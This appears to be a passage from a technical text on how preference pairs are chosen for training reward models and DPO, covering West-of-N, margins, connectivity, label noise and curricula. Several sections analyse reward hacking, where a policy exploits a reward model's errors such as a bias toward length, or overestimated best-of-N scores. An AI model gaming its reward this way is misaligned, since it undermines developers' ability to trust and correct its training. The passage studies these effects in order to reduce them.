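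A larger N widens the quality gap between the two responses, so a judge is less likely to order them wrongly, but it also requires more judging. A judge that scores responses one at a time has to score all N. A judge that compares two at a time can run a knockout tournament, which takes N − 1 comparisons to find the best. Finding the worst as well means matching the first-round losers against each other, for a total of 3N/2 − 2. With 64 responses, this comes to 94 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 2,016.

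### West-of-N

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, used best against worst to train reward models (the name joins "worst" and "best"). Their method needs no new human labels, because a model trained on existing pairs labels the new ones:

1. Train a labelling model on an existing set of preference pairs.
2. For each new prompt, sample N responses from the policy.
3. Find the two responses for which the labelling model is most confident that one beats the other. Label them chosen and rejected.
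4. Optionally, discard pairs in which that confidence is low, and pairs that the policy was unlikely to produce. Set both cut-offs on validation data.
5. Train a new reward model on an equal mix of old and new pairs.

The labelling model compares two responses and picks the better one, which tends to be more accurate than scoring each alone. The new reward model scores responses one at a time, as PPO requires.

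Pace and colleagues tested West-of-N on Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and UltraFeedback's general chat prompts. They trained the labelling model on half of the existing pairs, then sampled N = 64 responses to each prompt from the other half. This let them compare West-of-N with using the human labels for the second half. West-of-N raised accuracy on held-out human comparisons by up to about 2.3 percentage points, while doubling the human data raised it by about 1 point.

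They also compared the selection rules on the Reddit summaries. They measured each reward model's accuracy and how often the response it scored highest out of 64 beat an ordinary response from the policy. A separate model, trained on held-out human preferences, decided which response was better.

| Pairs added to half of the human data | Accuracy | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
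| Two random samples | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best against worst (West-of-N) | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Labelling two random samples made the reward model slightly worse, because many of the pairs were close in quality and the labelling model's labels are noisy on such pairs. Pairing the best sample with a random one lowered accuracy but improved best-of-64 selection.

Pace and colleagues also ran full reinforcement learning with PPO. On the summaries, GPT-4 chose the West-of-N policy's output more often than that of a policy whose reward model had learned from all the human pairs, or of one trained with AI-labelled pairs. These comparisons cover only the final policies, so they don't show how quality changed during training. The researchers also picked each final checkpoint by its reward-model score, which over-optimisation inflates.

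Since no person has judged anything new, part of the improvement probably comes from the labelling model. On the summaries, its accuracy was 72.5%, the same as the finished reward model's, so the new model may have learned to score single responses as well as the labelling model compares two. Pace and colleagues also point to the responses, which the policy was orders of magnitude more likely to produce than those in the human data. The results of filtering the pairs support both explanations. Keeping only confidently labelled pairs improved accuracy and best-of-64 selection. Dropping the least likely responses did less for accuracy but helped the reward model find better responses among the policy's own samples. A second round, with samples from the PPO-trained policy, lowered accuracy on the human pairs but improved best-of-64 selection again.

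### Testing the guarantee

Pace and colleagues prove that West-of-N labels are usually right, given one strong assumption. Write $P^*(a \succ b)$ for the true probability that $a$ is preferable to $b$, and $P_\theta(a \succ b)$ for the labelling model's estimate. Assume that the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth for every possible pair. As N grows, the search finds the pair with the highest estimate, so for any other pair $a, b$,

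$$P^*(y_c \succ y_r) \;\ge\; P_\theta(y_c \succ y_r) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; P_\theta(a \succ b) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; P^*(a \succ b) - 2\varepsilon.$$

If the policy can produce at least one pair whose order is certain, meaning $P^*(a \succ b) = 1$, then the West-of-N label is correct with probability at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$, or 90% when $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

But $\varepsilon$ is the largest error on any pair, not the average. If the labelling model is 95% sure of an order that only 20% of people would accept, even on one pair, then $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.75 and the guarantee is worthless. Searching for the most confident labels is likely to find such pairs. If 1% of a policy's responses have a flaw that the labelling model scores highest, at least one flawed response appears among two samples for 2% of prompts, among 16 samples for 15%, and among 64 samples for 47%. In each case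 a flawed response becomes the chosen one, and the new reward model learns to score it highly.

A larger N can make the labels more accurate while also making a spurious feature more predictive. Suppose the labelling model scores each response as its quality plus half its length, where the two are independent and measured in standard deviations. With N = 2, the chosen response is higher in quality in 85% of pairs and longer in 65%. If the highest-scoring of 64 samples is paired with the lowest-scoring, nearly every label is correct, but the chosen response is longer in about 95% of pairs. A reward model could then order almost all of the pairs correctly by length alone.

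In the first of these problems, which statisticians call the winner's curse, the top-scoring candidate is often one whose score is too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses this for best-of-N sampling, where it can cause the rise and fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same bias in models that control robots. As N grew, selection increasingly favoured actions with overestimated scores. Choosing at random among the high scorers, with higher scores more likely to be picked, helped only modestly.

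How serious the problem is depends on the labelling model's errors at the very top. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, derive this from the average true quality $Q(u)$ of responses at score quantile $u$. The best of N samples has average quality

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

At N = 64, half the weight falls on roughly the top 1% of scores. $V$ can fall as N grows only if $Q$ decreases over some range of scores, meaning that higher-scoring responses in that range are worse on average.

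If the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed, they only slow the gains in quality from a larger N. With Laplace errors, which are large more often, quality levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are more common still, quality eventually falls back to that of a random response, because extreme scores then come mostly from extreme errors. Even normal errors can make the selected response worse than a random one if they are larger on bad responses than on good ones. In one simulation of this case, the scorer ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly, but selection still got worse at large N. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to use for picking extremes.

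On real responses, Gui and colleagues found few such failures. They tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, and found failures only in code generation. They also scored 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics sets. Accuracy did not clearly decline for any reward model given both question and answer. When they removed the question from one model's input, its best N on the harder set fell from 64 to 4, and by N = 256 it had lost six points of accuracy. But these tasks all have checkable answers, and open-ended chat leaves more room for a polished but poor response to score highly.

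Pace and colleagues raised the danger but saw no sign of it up to N = 64. On the Reddit summaries, GPT-4 agreed with a larger share of West-of-N labels as N grew. That is reassuring for short summaries (they capped theirs at 128 tokens), though GPT-4 may share some of the labelling model's errors.

### What a reward model learns from best-of-N pairs

Even with a perfect judge, the selection rule affects the scores that the reward model learns. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from how often each response appears as chosen, $p_c(y)$, and how often as rejected, $p_r(y)$. If the developer draws the two responses independently, then in a pair made up of $a$ and $b$, the probability that $a$ is the chosen one is

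$$\frac{p_c(a)\,p_r(b)}{p_c(a)\,p_r(b)+p_c(b)\,p_r(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_c(a)}{p_r(a)} - \log\frac{p_c(b)}{p_r(b)}\right).$$

This is exactly the Bradley–Terry model, with $\log\,(p_c(y)/p_r(y))$ as the score. With enough data, the reward model learns how much more often each response appears as chosen than as rejected.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, apply this result to best-of-N pairs. The easiest case to solve takes the chosen response from the best of N samples and draws the rejected one separately from the same policy. Let $F$ be a response's quality quantile, so that $F = 0.9$ means it is better than 90% of what the policy produces. If quality varies continuously, the best of N samples is $N F^{N-1}$ times as likely as an ordinary sample to be at that quantile. The learned score is the logarithm of this ratio, $(N-1)\log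 F$ plus a constant, and the margin between two responses is

$$m = (N-1)\log\frac{F}{F'}.$$

For a response at quantile 0.9 and another at 0.5, the numbers are:

| N | Margin | Probability that the better one is chosen | Chance that a chosen response is below the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 64% | 1 in 4 |
| 4 | 1.76 | 85% | 1 in 16 |
| 16 | 8.82 | 99.99% | 1 in 65,536 |

The order of the responses is always correct, but the distances between them are uneven and depend on N and on the policy. At N = 16, the margin between quantiles 0.5 and 0.1 is 24, while the margin between 0.99 and 0.9 is only 1.4. Training on best-against-random pairs therefore produces a reward that is steep among bad responses and nearly flat among good ones, which are the responses a policy reaches as it improves. Using the worst of N separate samples as the rejected response adds $(N-1)\log\frac{1-F'}{1-F}$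 to the margin. The margin between 0.99 and 0.9 then rises to 36, but the reward model would have to extrapolate, because almost no pair in the data would compare two responses that good.

In practice, both responses come from the same N samples. With a perfect judge, the chosen response is always the better one, so the loss pushes the margin between their scores up without limit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the model's scores are bounded, the learned reward approaches the simple case as N grows. The difference shrinks at least as fast as $1/(N-1)$ when the best response is paired with a random one, and exponentially when it is paired with the worst. The formulas are therefore least reliable when N is small.

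### Margin against connectivity

Wide margins make learning easier, because an error in the estimated margin reverses the order of two responses only if it is larger than the true margin. This favors making N as large as possible. But with a large N, nearly every pair contains a response from the very top of the score range, so the data contain little information about how ordinary responses compare with one another.

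Pukdee and colleagues measure this loss with a quantity they call connectivity. Take two candidate reward models, $f$ and $g$, and write $m_f$ and $m_g$ for the margins they give to a pair. Connectivity is

$$\lambda = \min_{f,g}\;\frac{\text{average of } (m_f-m_g)^2 \text{ over training pairs}}{\text{average of } (m_f-m_g)^2 \text{ over test pairs}}.$$

If $\lambda$ is close to zero, two reward models can nearly agree on all the training pairs but disagree on the test pairs, and the training pairs can't be used to determine which model is right.

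In an earlier paper, the same researchers computed both quantities for four public datasets. They trained a linear scoring layer on a fixed Llama 3.1 8B, with 10,000 pairs from each dataset, and tested every model on UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogues) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
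| SHP (Reddit answers) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but beat both datasets that emphasise safety, plausibly because of its high connectivity. Connectivity matches accuracy only loosely, though. PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but slightly higher accuracy, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test data.

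Connectivity can be pictured as a graph with a dot for each possible response and a line for each comparison in the data. If the best of N samples is paired with a separate random sample, the graph approaches a star as N grows, with every line leading to the single best response. If the best is paired with the worst, the graph approaches a single line. The star still connects every response, which fits the theory because the proved upper limit on connectivity includes a term that does not shrink with N. But a second-rate response and a terrible one both lose to the best, and few pairs show which of the two is better.

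A lower bound on accuracy combines the two effects. For any threshold $k > 0$,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr\!\left(\left|\log\frac{F}{F'}\right| \ge k + \frac{M}{N}\right) - \frac{D\,C(n)}{N^2 k^2 \lambda},$$

where $M$ and $D$ are constants and $C(n)$ shrinks as the number of pairs $n$ grows. The first term is the share of test pairs that are far enough apart in quality. The second is the penalty for estimation error, in which a larger N helps through $N^2$ and hurts through $\lambda$. With few pairs the penalty is large and wide margins are valuable. With many pairs there is less error for the margins to absorb. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labelled pairs are scarce, and a small N when they are plentiful.

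### How large should N be?

The first test of this used synthetic data with 16 possible responses and a known true reward. With few pairs, larger N gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 matched or beat larger N, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to ten percentage points.

The second test used Llama 3.1 8B responses to UltraFeedback prompts, with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 as the judge. Larger N again helped when pairs were few. A reward model trained on 2,048 pairs at N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs at N = 2. With more data, models trained at small N matched those trained at larger N but never surpassed them, unlike in the synthetic test. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity may matter less here because the test pairs do not cover all responses evenly.

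Which of those two datasets is cheaper depends on how the judge works:

| | 2,048 pairs, N = 16 | 8,192 pairs, N = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to generate | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Comparisons to find every chosen response | 30,720 | 8,192 |

The smaller dataset needs twice as much generation, but Pukdee and colleagues argue that it saves labelling. They say that finding the best of N responses takes at most $\log_2 N$ comparisons. However, $\log_2 N$ is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes N − 1 comparisons, and each comparison is itself a labelled pair that could go into the training data. So for a judge who compares two responses at a time, N = 2 needs less generation and less labelling. A large N saves labelling only when picking the best of 16 takes little more effort than picking the better of two, which may be true of images but is unlikely for long answers.

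The UltraFeedback experiment also leaves out the main danger of a large N, which is judge error. Skywork-Reward-V2 both picked the training pairs and labelled the test pairs, so by construction it made no mistakes. With an imperfect judge, the best N could be much smaller. The experiment also measured only accuracy and did not include best-of-N selection or policy training.

### Changing which responses compete

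Raising N widens every margin. To widen particular margins, a developer can instead change the mix of responses. In the formula above, the margin between two responses depends on $F$ and $F'$, whose difference is the share of the policy's responses that lie between the two in quality. Adding responses in that quality range pushes the two further apart in the learned reward.

Pukdee and colleagues tried this with best-against-random pairs on a safety dataset, grade-school mathematics problems and UltraFeedback. They picked a band covering 30% of the policy's responses by score, then either favoured or avoided that band when choosing each set of four candidates. Under their sampling rule, favouring a band raises its share of the candidates from 30% to about 68%, and avoiding it cuts the share to about 8%. They trained each reward model on only 512 pairs.

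For safety, favouring the lowest-scoring band improved accuracy most, and favouring the highest lowered it substantially. The important comparisons in safety are between harmful and acceptable answers, with mediocre answers falling in between. In mathematics, avoiding the middle band helped and favouring the top band hurt. The policy was already good at these problems, and most of its responses scored about as high as the correct answers in the test, so adding more high-scoring responses did not help separate right answers from plausible wrong ones. On UltraFeedback, favouring the middle or upper bands lowered accuracy and avoiding them raised it, which suggests that general chat needs responses from across the whole range.

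The safety result fits the theory best. The researchers describe part of the evidence for general chat as weaker. The mathematics test is flawed because it kept a pair only if Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the correct answer at least two points above the wrong one. This removed all the cases a policy could exploit, where the model scored the wrong answer higher. Reshaping also requires more sampling, since filling four places from a favoured band takes about nine samples on average.

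### Rejecting a response that is bad but not the worst

For DPO, the lowest-scoring response is a poor choice for the rejected one. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt from each of four models and scored them with an existing reward model. They marked seven positions in each prompt's scores: the lowest, the highest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations either side of the mean. They trained a policy on each of the 21 possible pairings of these positions. They also repeated part of the experiment for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 responses per prompt. The table gives its length-corrected win rates against reference answers. Before training, the model won about 24% of the time.

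| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: two standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| One below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| One above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Two above | 28.4% | – |

Using a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean, instead of the lowest-scoring one, added 7 to 11 points. Pairing the best response with the worst also gave poorer results as the pool grew, falling from 45.2% with five samples to 42.0% with 400. Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend taking the chosen response from all the samples and the rejected one from the worst of five. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but judging by the table, this smaller gap lowers performance only slightly. Under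 this rule, performance generally improved as the pool grew from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop at the end for one model.

They attribute the decline to overfitting, because pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy. Their mathematical argument is less convincing because it treats the gap between the two reward-model scores as the margin inside the DPO loss, which starts at zero for every pair, whatever the scores. A simpler possible explanation is that the worst of 400 responses often has an obvious flaw, so a policy can learn to avoid it without learning about ordinary mistakes.

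The results for reward models are different. Pace and colleagues found that pairing the best response with the worst clearly beat pairing it with a random one. On UltraFeedback, Pukdee and colleagues found that pairing best with worst did better than pairing best with random when there were few pairs, and about the same when there were many. Unlike reward-model training, DPO directly lowers the probability of the rejected response, which achieves little if the policy would almost never have produced it. None of these studies trained a reward model with rejected responses two standard deviations below the mean, so it is unknown whether the DPO result carries over to reward models.

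## Choosing how hard the pairs should be

The rule for picking two responses out of N also affects how hard the pair is for a reward model to order. The best and worst responses usually make an easy pair, while two random samples often make a hard one. But "hard" can mean three different things, and a method that works well for one kind of hard pair can do harm when used on another.

In a close pair, the two responses are nearly equal in quality. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) give an example from Anthropic's dialogue data in which both responses are reasonable guides to making pizza at home, and the chosen one opens by congratulating the user on an engagement. In a mislabelled pair, one response is clearly better but the label names the other. In the same data, a user asks what "antisocial" means. In the chosen reply, the assistant says it doesn't understand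 the question, while the rejected reply is a good definition. In a misleading pair, the label is right, but the rejected response has more of some spurious feature, such as length or polish, that usually goes with better responses. Park and colleagues' off-topic pairs are misleading because the rejected response is GPT-4's polished answer to the wrong question.

| Kind of pair | Reward model's margin | Fresh judgements |
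|---|---|---|
| Close | Near zero | Split |
| Mislabelled | Often strongly negative | Mostly against the label |
| Misleading | Often negative | Mostly with the label |

Mislabelled and misleading pairs look alike in a reward model's scores, since in both cases the model ranks the responses in the opposite order to the label. But training on a misleading pair corrects a mistake that a policy could exploit, while training on a mislabelled pair teaches the model something false.

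### What a close pair can teach

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' true scores determines how often judges pick the worse one. They pick it 45% of the time when the gap is 0.2, and about 5% of the time when it is 3. A majority vote on a pair with a gap of 0.2 would need about 270 labels to be as accurate as a single label on a pair with a gap of 3.

However, each label on the close pair carries more information about the size of the gap. Let $p=\sigma(m)$ be the probability that a judge prefers the first response, where $m$ is the true gap. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $m$ is $1-p$ if the judge picks the first response and $-p$ if the judge picks the second. The average of its square is called the Fisher information, and it measures how precisely one label pins down $m$:

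$$I = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The information per label is 0.248 for a gap of 0.2 and 0.045 for a gap of 3, so the close pair gives over five times as much. The wide pair gives less because its label is so predictable.

The close pair still needs more labels because its gap is small. With $n$ labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. After 100 labels, the standard error is 0.2 for the close pair, as large as the gap. For the wide pair it is 0.47, less than a sixth of the gap.

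A reward model doesn't need hundreds of labels on one pair, because it learns from all the pairs together. If thousands of close pairs each contain one response that is slightly more accurate and another that is slightly clearer, the combined labels show how people weigh accuracy against clarity, even though each label is nearly random.

This no longer holds if judges break ties systematically. Suppose judges add 0.5 to the score of the longer response. When two responses are equally good, the judge picks the longer one 62% of the time. When the true gap is 3, the judge picks the better response 97% of the time if it is longer and 92% if it is shorter, so length makes little difference. A reward model is therefore most likely to pick up the judges' biases from close pairs.

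### Training without the hard pairs

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained ten reward models and measured each pair's preference strength by their average margin on it. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels more often on stronger pairs. The researchers then ranked the pairs by strength and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. The weakest fifth of the pairs, where the average margin was negative, made the reward model worse, and the next fifth left it near chance. The other pairs helped, although the strongest tenth was not the best set to train on alone.

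Zhang and colleagues measured how the choice of pairs affects the policy. They trained a reward model on about 17,000 dialogues for several epochs and recorded each pair's average loss and how much its loss varied. They then trained new reward models on different halves of the data, used PPO to train a policy against each, and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with supervised reference answers.

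| Pairs used to train the reward model | Helpfulness, wins / losses | Harmlessness, wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Half with the lowest loss | 40.7% / 21.6% | 64.3% / 17.7% |
| All pairs | 32.0% / 25.0% | 40.3% / 20.7% |
| Half with the highest loss | 20.3% / 30.0% | 34.0% / 20.0% |
| Half with the most variable loss | 25.3% / 47.4% | 23.3% / 18.0% |

Training on half the data worked better than training on all of it, so some of the discarded pairs were harmful. But the discarded, high-loss half probably contains all three kinds of hard pair. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of the labels in open datasets are wrong. Even 40% is less than half the data, so some of the discarded pairs were correctly labelled.

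In a controlled experiment on wrong labels, Zhang and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels at random, trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on them, and ran PPO against it, with a separate reward model supplying the gold score. The gold score kept improving with clean labels, but with the partly reversed set it declined late in training and the policy moved further from its starting point. The final policy won 74.3% of its comparisons with clean labels and 48.7% with the partly reversed set. This is direct evidence that label noise can cause over-optimisation. In best-of-N selection, a milder test, Aouad and colleagues found that more data kept helping even with a third of the labels wrong.

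The simplest way to remove close pairs is to filter by the score gap. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a first reward model on about 120,000 of Anthropic's pairs and ranked the pairs by the absolute difference between its two scores. They kept the top 40% to 90%, trained a new reward model on those, and used it to train a policy with PPO. For three policies of 3 to 7 billion parameters, the best filtered set raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, by 5 to 11 percentage points over using all the pairs. Random subsets of the same sizes nearly always did worse than the filtered sets. A similar filter raised DPO's win rate from 66.8% to 73.6%.

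Keeping between 40% and 60% of the pairs worked best, and keeping too few generally lowered performance. Lin and colleagues suspect that the clearest pairs alone teach too simple a preference. They chose the best share using the same 512 test prompts they used to report results, which probably exaggerates the gain a little. The filtered and unfiltered reward models had similar accuracy on held-out pairs, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the improvement in the policies.

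Their theoretical case for the filter is weaker than the experiment. It rests on the difference between the loss on one label and the average loss over many judges. If the label names the better response, this difference is $m(1-\sigma(m))$, where $m$ is the gap. Lin and colleagues treat the two factors as independent and conclude that wide gaps are best. But the product is only 0.09 at a gap of 0.2, rises to 0.28 near 1.3, and falls to 0.14 at 3, so the difference is largest at moderate gaps rather than for the closest pairs.

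### What a filter throws away

Filtering by the absolute gap between the two reward scores removes close pairs but keeps any pair where the first reward model scores the rejected response much higher than the chosen one. Filtering by loss or by the signed margin removes those pairs too, whether the label or the reward model is wrong.

In the earlier example, a reward model that mostly follows polish had a margin of −2 on a misleading pair. On an ordinary pair with the wrong label, its margin would be −4. Dropping every pair with a negative margin removes both the mislabelled pair and the misleading one. The remaining pairs fit the reward model's bias toward polish, so its accuracy on them looks excellent.

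Zhang and colleagues call this confirmation bias and try to reduce it by training two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model selects the 70% to 80% of pairs on which its loss is lowest, and the other model trains on them. When 40% of the labels in Anthropic's pairs were reversed, this method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 64.4% to 74.4%. A single model that filtered its own data reached 67.6%. With the original labels, the two-model method raised accuracy from 66.5% to 77.6%, while combining two independently trained models gave 68.8%.

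Two models can catch each other's random errors, but if the longer response is better in most pairs, both will probably learn to favour length and reject the pairs where the shorter response is better. This test also reversed labels at random, and random errors are easier to catch than the consistent mistakes of a biased judge.

Even when errors are random, a filter's precision depends on how common they are. With 40% of the labels reversed, 83% of the pairs in the highest-loss 40% were mislabelled, so the filter removed 83% of the wrong labels and about 11% of the right ones. If those rates held in a dataset with only 10% wrong labels, more than half of the pairs it removed would be correctly labelled.

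Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) faced this trade-off with safety pairs in *Skywork-Reward*. They wanted their reward model to prefer refusals of harmful requests disguised as innocent ones, and helpful answers to innocent requests that look harmful. When they added all these pairs to the training data, the model's general performance fell by more than its safety improved. They then kept only the pairs that an earlier version of the reward model already ranked correctly. This filtering improved safety with almost no loss elsewhere, but it left out every pair the earlier model got wrong.

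### Softer labels and wider margins

Instead of deleting a doubtful pair, a developer can make the loss less demanding. Label smoothing assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong and uses

$$L = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

Here $m$ is the reward model's margin. The loss is lowest at $m=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, or 2.2 for $\varepsilon=0.1$, so training does not push the scores further apart than that. But smoothing only slightly reduces the effect of a wrong label with a large negative margin. The gradient weight becomes $1-\varepsilon-\sigma(m)$, so at a margin of −4 it is 0.88, compared with 0.98 without smoothing.

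Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Averaged over their tests, smoothing left accuracy at 72.6% with the original labels. It raised accuracy from 67.8% to 69.9% when they reversed 20% of the labels, but lowered it from 62.8% to 61.9% when they reversed 40%.

Smoothing treats every pair alike, although some labels are much more doubtful than others. If several judges have labelled a pair, the share that prefers each response can serve as the target. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* describes a similar method for pairs with only one label. The method gives each pair its own scaling parameter, which is small for ambiguous pairs, so their scores end up closer together, and large for clear ones, so their scores end up further apart.

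Other methods demand a wider gap. Adding a required margin $\delta$ to the loss gives

$$L = -\log\sigma(m-\delta).$$

With $\delta=1$, a pair at margin 2 has a gradient weight of 0.27 instead of 0.12, so training keeps widening its margin for longer. This makes sense for a strong preference, but for a close pair it pushes the reward model to give very different scores to responses of nearly equal quality, and a spurious feature may be the easiest way to separate them.

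Setting a different $\delta$ for each pair requires knowing how strong each preference is. Ratings can provide this information, but people may use a rating scale inconsistently. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, 2025) instead proposes asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger and using their answers to set the margins. A DPO version of this method produced better responses than other margin-based methods.

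Margins did not help in the Skywork-Reward experiments. Liu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model on 80,000 pairs with each of eight losses and compared the results on RewardBench.

| Loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 93.8 |
| Bradley–Terry with a temperature | 93.7 |
| Focal loss, which gives hard pairs extra weight | 93.6 |
| Focal loss with a penalty for near-ties | 93.4 |
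| Hinge loss, which requires a fixed margin | 93.3 |
| Tempered logarithm | 92.9 |
| Squared distance from a fixed margin | 92.3 |
| Separate correct-or-incorrect labels | 87.6 |

The plain loss did best, but its lead over the next few losses is too small to mean much. About 5,000 of the training prompts overlapped with RewardBench, and removing them raised the score by 0.5 points, as much as the gap between the plain loss and the hinge loss. The margins were also the same for every pair, so the experiment did not test margins that depend on the strength of the preference. The results give no reason to abandon the plain loss, but because the experiment measured only accuracy, they don't show whether another loss would make a reward model harder to exploit.

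### From easy pairs to hard ones

A curriculum trains the reward model on easier pairs first and adds at least some of the hard ones later. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, used one to train PRISM, a reward model that scores each reasoning step instead of the whole response. Existing models of this type often accept plausible but wrong steps, and a policy can exploit that.

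Agrawal and colleagues show why accepting wrong answers is worse than rejecting right ones. Suppose a scorer accepts every right answer and a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, and best-of-N picks one of the accepted answers. If a share $p$ of all answers is right, then however large N is, the accuracy cannot exceed

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha}.$$

With $p=0.2$, reducing $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.25 raises this ceiling from 33% to 50%. Rejecting some right answers, by contrast, only increases the number of samples needed.

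Each PRISM pair contains a right and a wrong next step for the same partial solution. About 26,000 pairs came from existing human labels. Agrawal and colleagues expanded the set to about 220,000 by taking a later step from the same solution and using it too early, as the wrong next step. For example, the root of a quadratic equation might appear before the working that leads to it. Such a step may be true and is clearly relevant, but it does not follow from the steps so far.

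They scored every pair with the model, dropped those it misordered, and sorted the rest into four groups by margin. They then trained on a total of 132,000 pairs, from the widest margins to the narrowest. On PRMBench, a test of step-by-step judgement, the share of wrong steps the model accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the share of right steps it rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%.

The order of the pairs explains little of this improvement. With the same 12,000 human-labelled pairs, the model accepted 61.1% of wrong steps without the curriculum and 60.6% with it. Most of the improvement came with the larger set of pairs. Comparing steps directly also mattered, because a model trained on the larger set with a standard correct-or-incorrect loss accepted 67.0% of wrong steps.

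PRISM also improved best-of-N selection and guided search. In reinforcement learning with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, replacing the original reward model with PRISM's raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 31.2% to 42.5%. Accuracy rose only from 14.2% to 15.8% on a harder set and fell slightly on two others. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, overall scores barely changed or got worse. These hard pairs made the reward model stricter, and the stricter model was more useful on some tasks but not others.

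In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings, then used DPO to train a policy on 5,000 pairs from each group. The smaller the gap, the worse the policy. One possible reason is that two similar responses share much of their wording, so when DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response, it can also lower the probability of the chosen one.

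They then used DPO only on the easier pairs, in order from the widest gap to the narrowest. For the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5, they trained the policy to imitate the chosen response and ignored the rejected one. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general requests, from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%. On Arena-Hard, a harder benchmark, the win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 1 lowered the AlpacaEval 2 result to 6.5%, below ordinary DPO.

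This method has no direct equivalent for reward models. A close pair can contain two good responses, and a policy can learn from either one regardless of which is slightly better. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss learns only from the comparison, which is unreliable when the pair is close.

### Choosing which comparisons to label

Filters and curricula work on pairs that already have labels. In active selection, a developer decides which unlabelled pairs are worth sending to a judge. The information formula shows what to look for. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of a response's features, and let $d$ be the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. One label then adds

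$$p(1-p)\,d\,d^{\top}$$

to the information about the weights. The first factor is largest when the reward model expects a near-tie. The second is largest when the responses differ a great deal. A terse, correct answer and a friendly answer with a small mistake may be worth labelling, whereas two near-copies are not, although both pairs may have a margin close to zero. A standard approach in statistics is to choose a batch that makes the determinant of the summed information large, which favours pairs that differ in many different ways.

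The weakness of this approach is that $p$ comes from the current reward model. If the model is confidently wrong about a pair, with a margin of 4 in favour of the worse response, $p(1-p)$ is only 0.018, compared with 0.25 for an expected tie. Active selection would therefore skip the errors that a policy is likely to find. Selecting by disagreement between several reward models also misses errors that all of them share. In the early experiments of Christiano and colleagues, this method sometimes did worse than choosing pairs at random.

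The variety of the pairs also determines connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons cover those in the test. Pukdee and colleagues show that when the score is a weighted sum of features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. It is close to zero if the training pairs hardly differ in some feature or combination of features, because their labels then provide almost no information about the weight of that feature or combination.

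In a synthetic test with 16 possible responses, Pukdee and colleagues kept the true scores fixed and varied the rejected responses from mostly bad to mostly good. Both extremes lowered connectivity. Low connectivity reliably came with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing rejected responses to increase connectivity improved accuracy when the gaps between true scores were wide, but not when they were so narrow that the labels were mostly noise.

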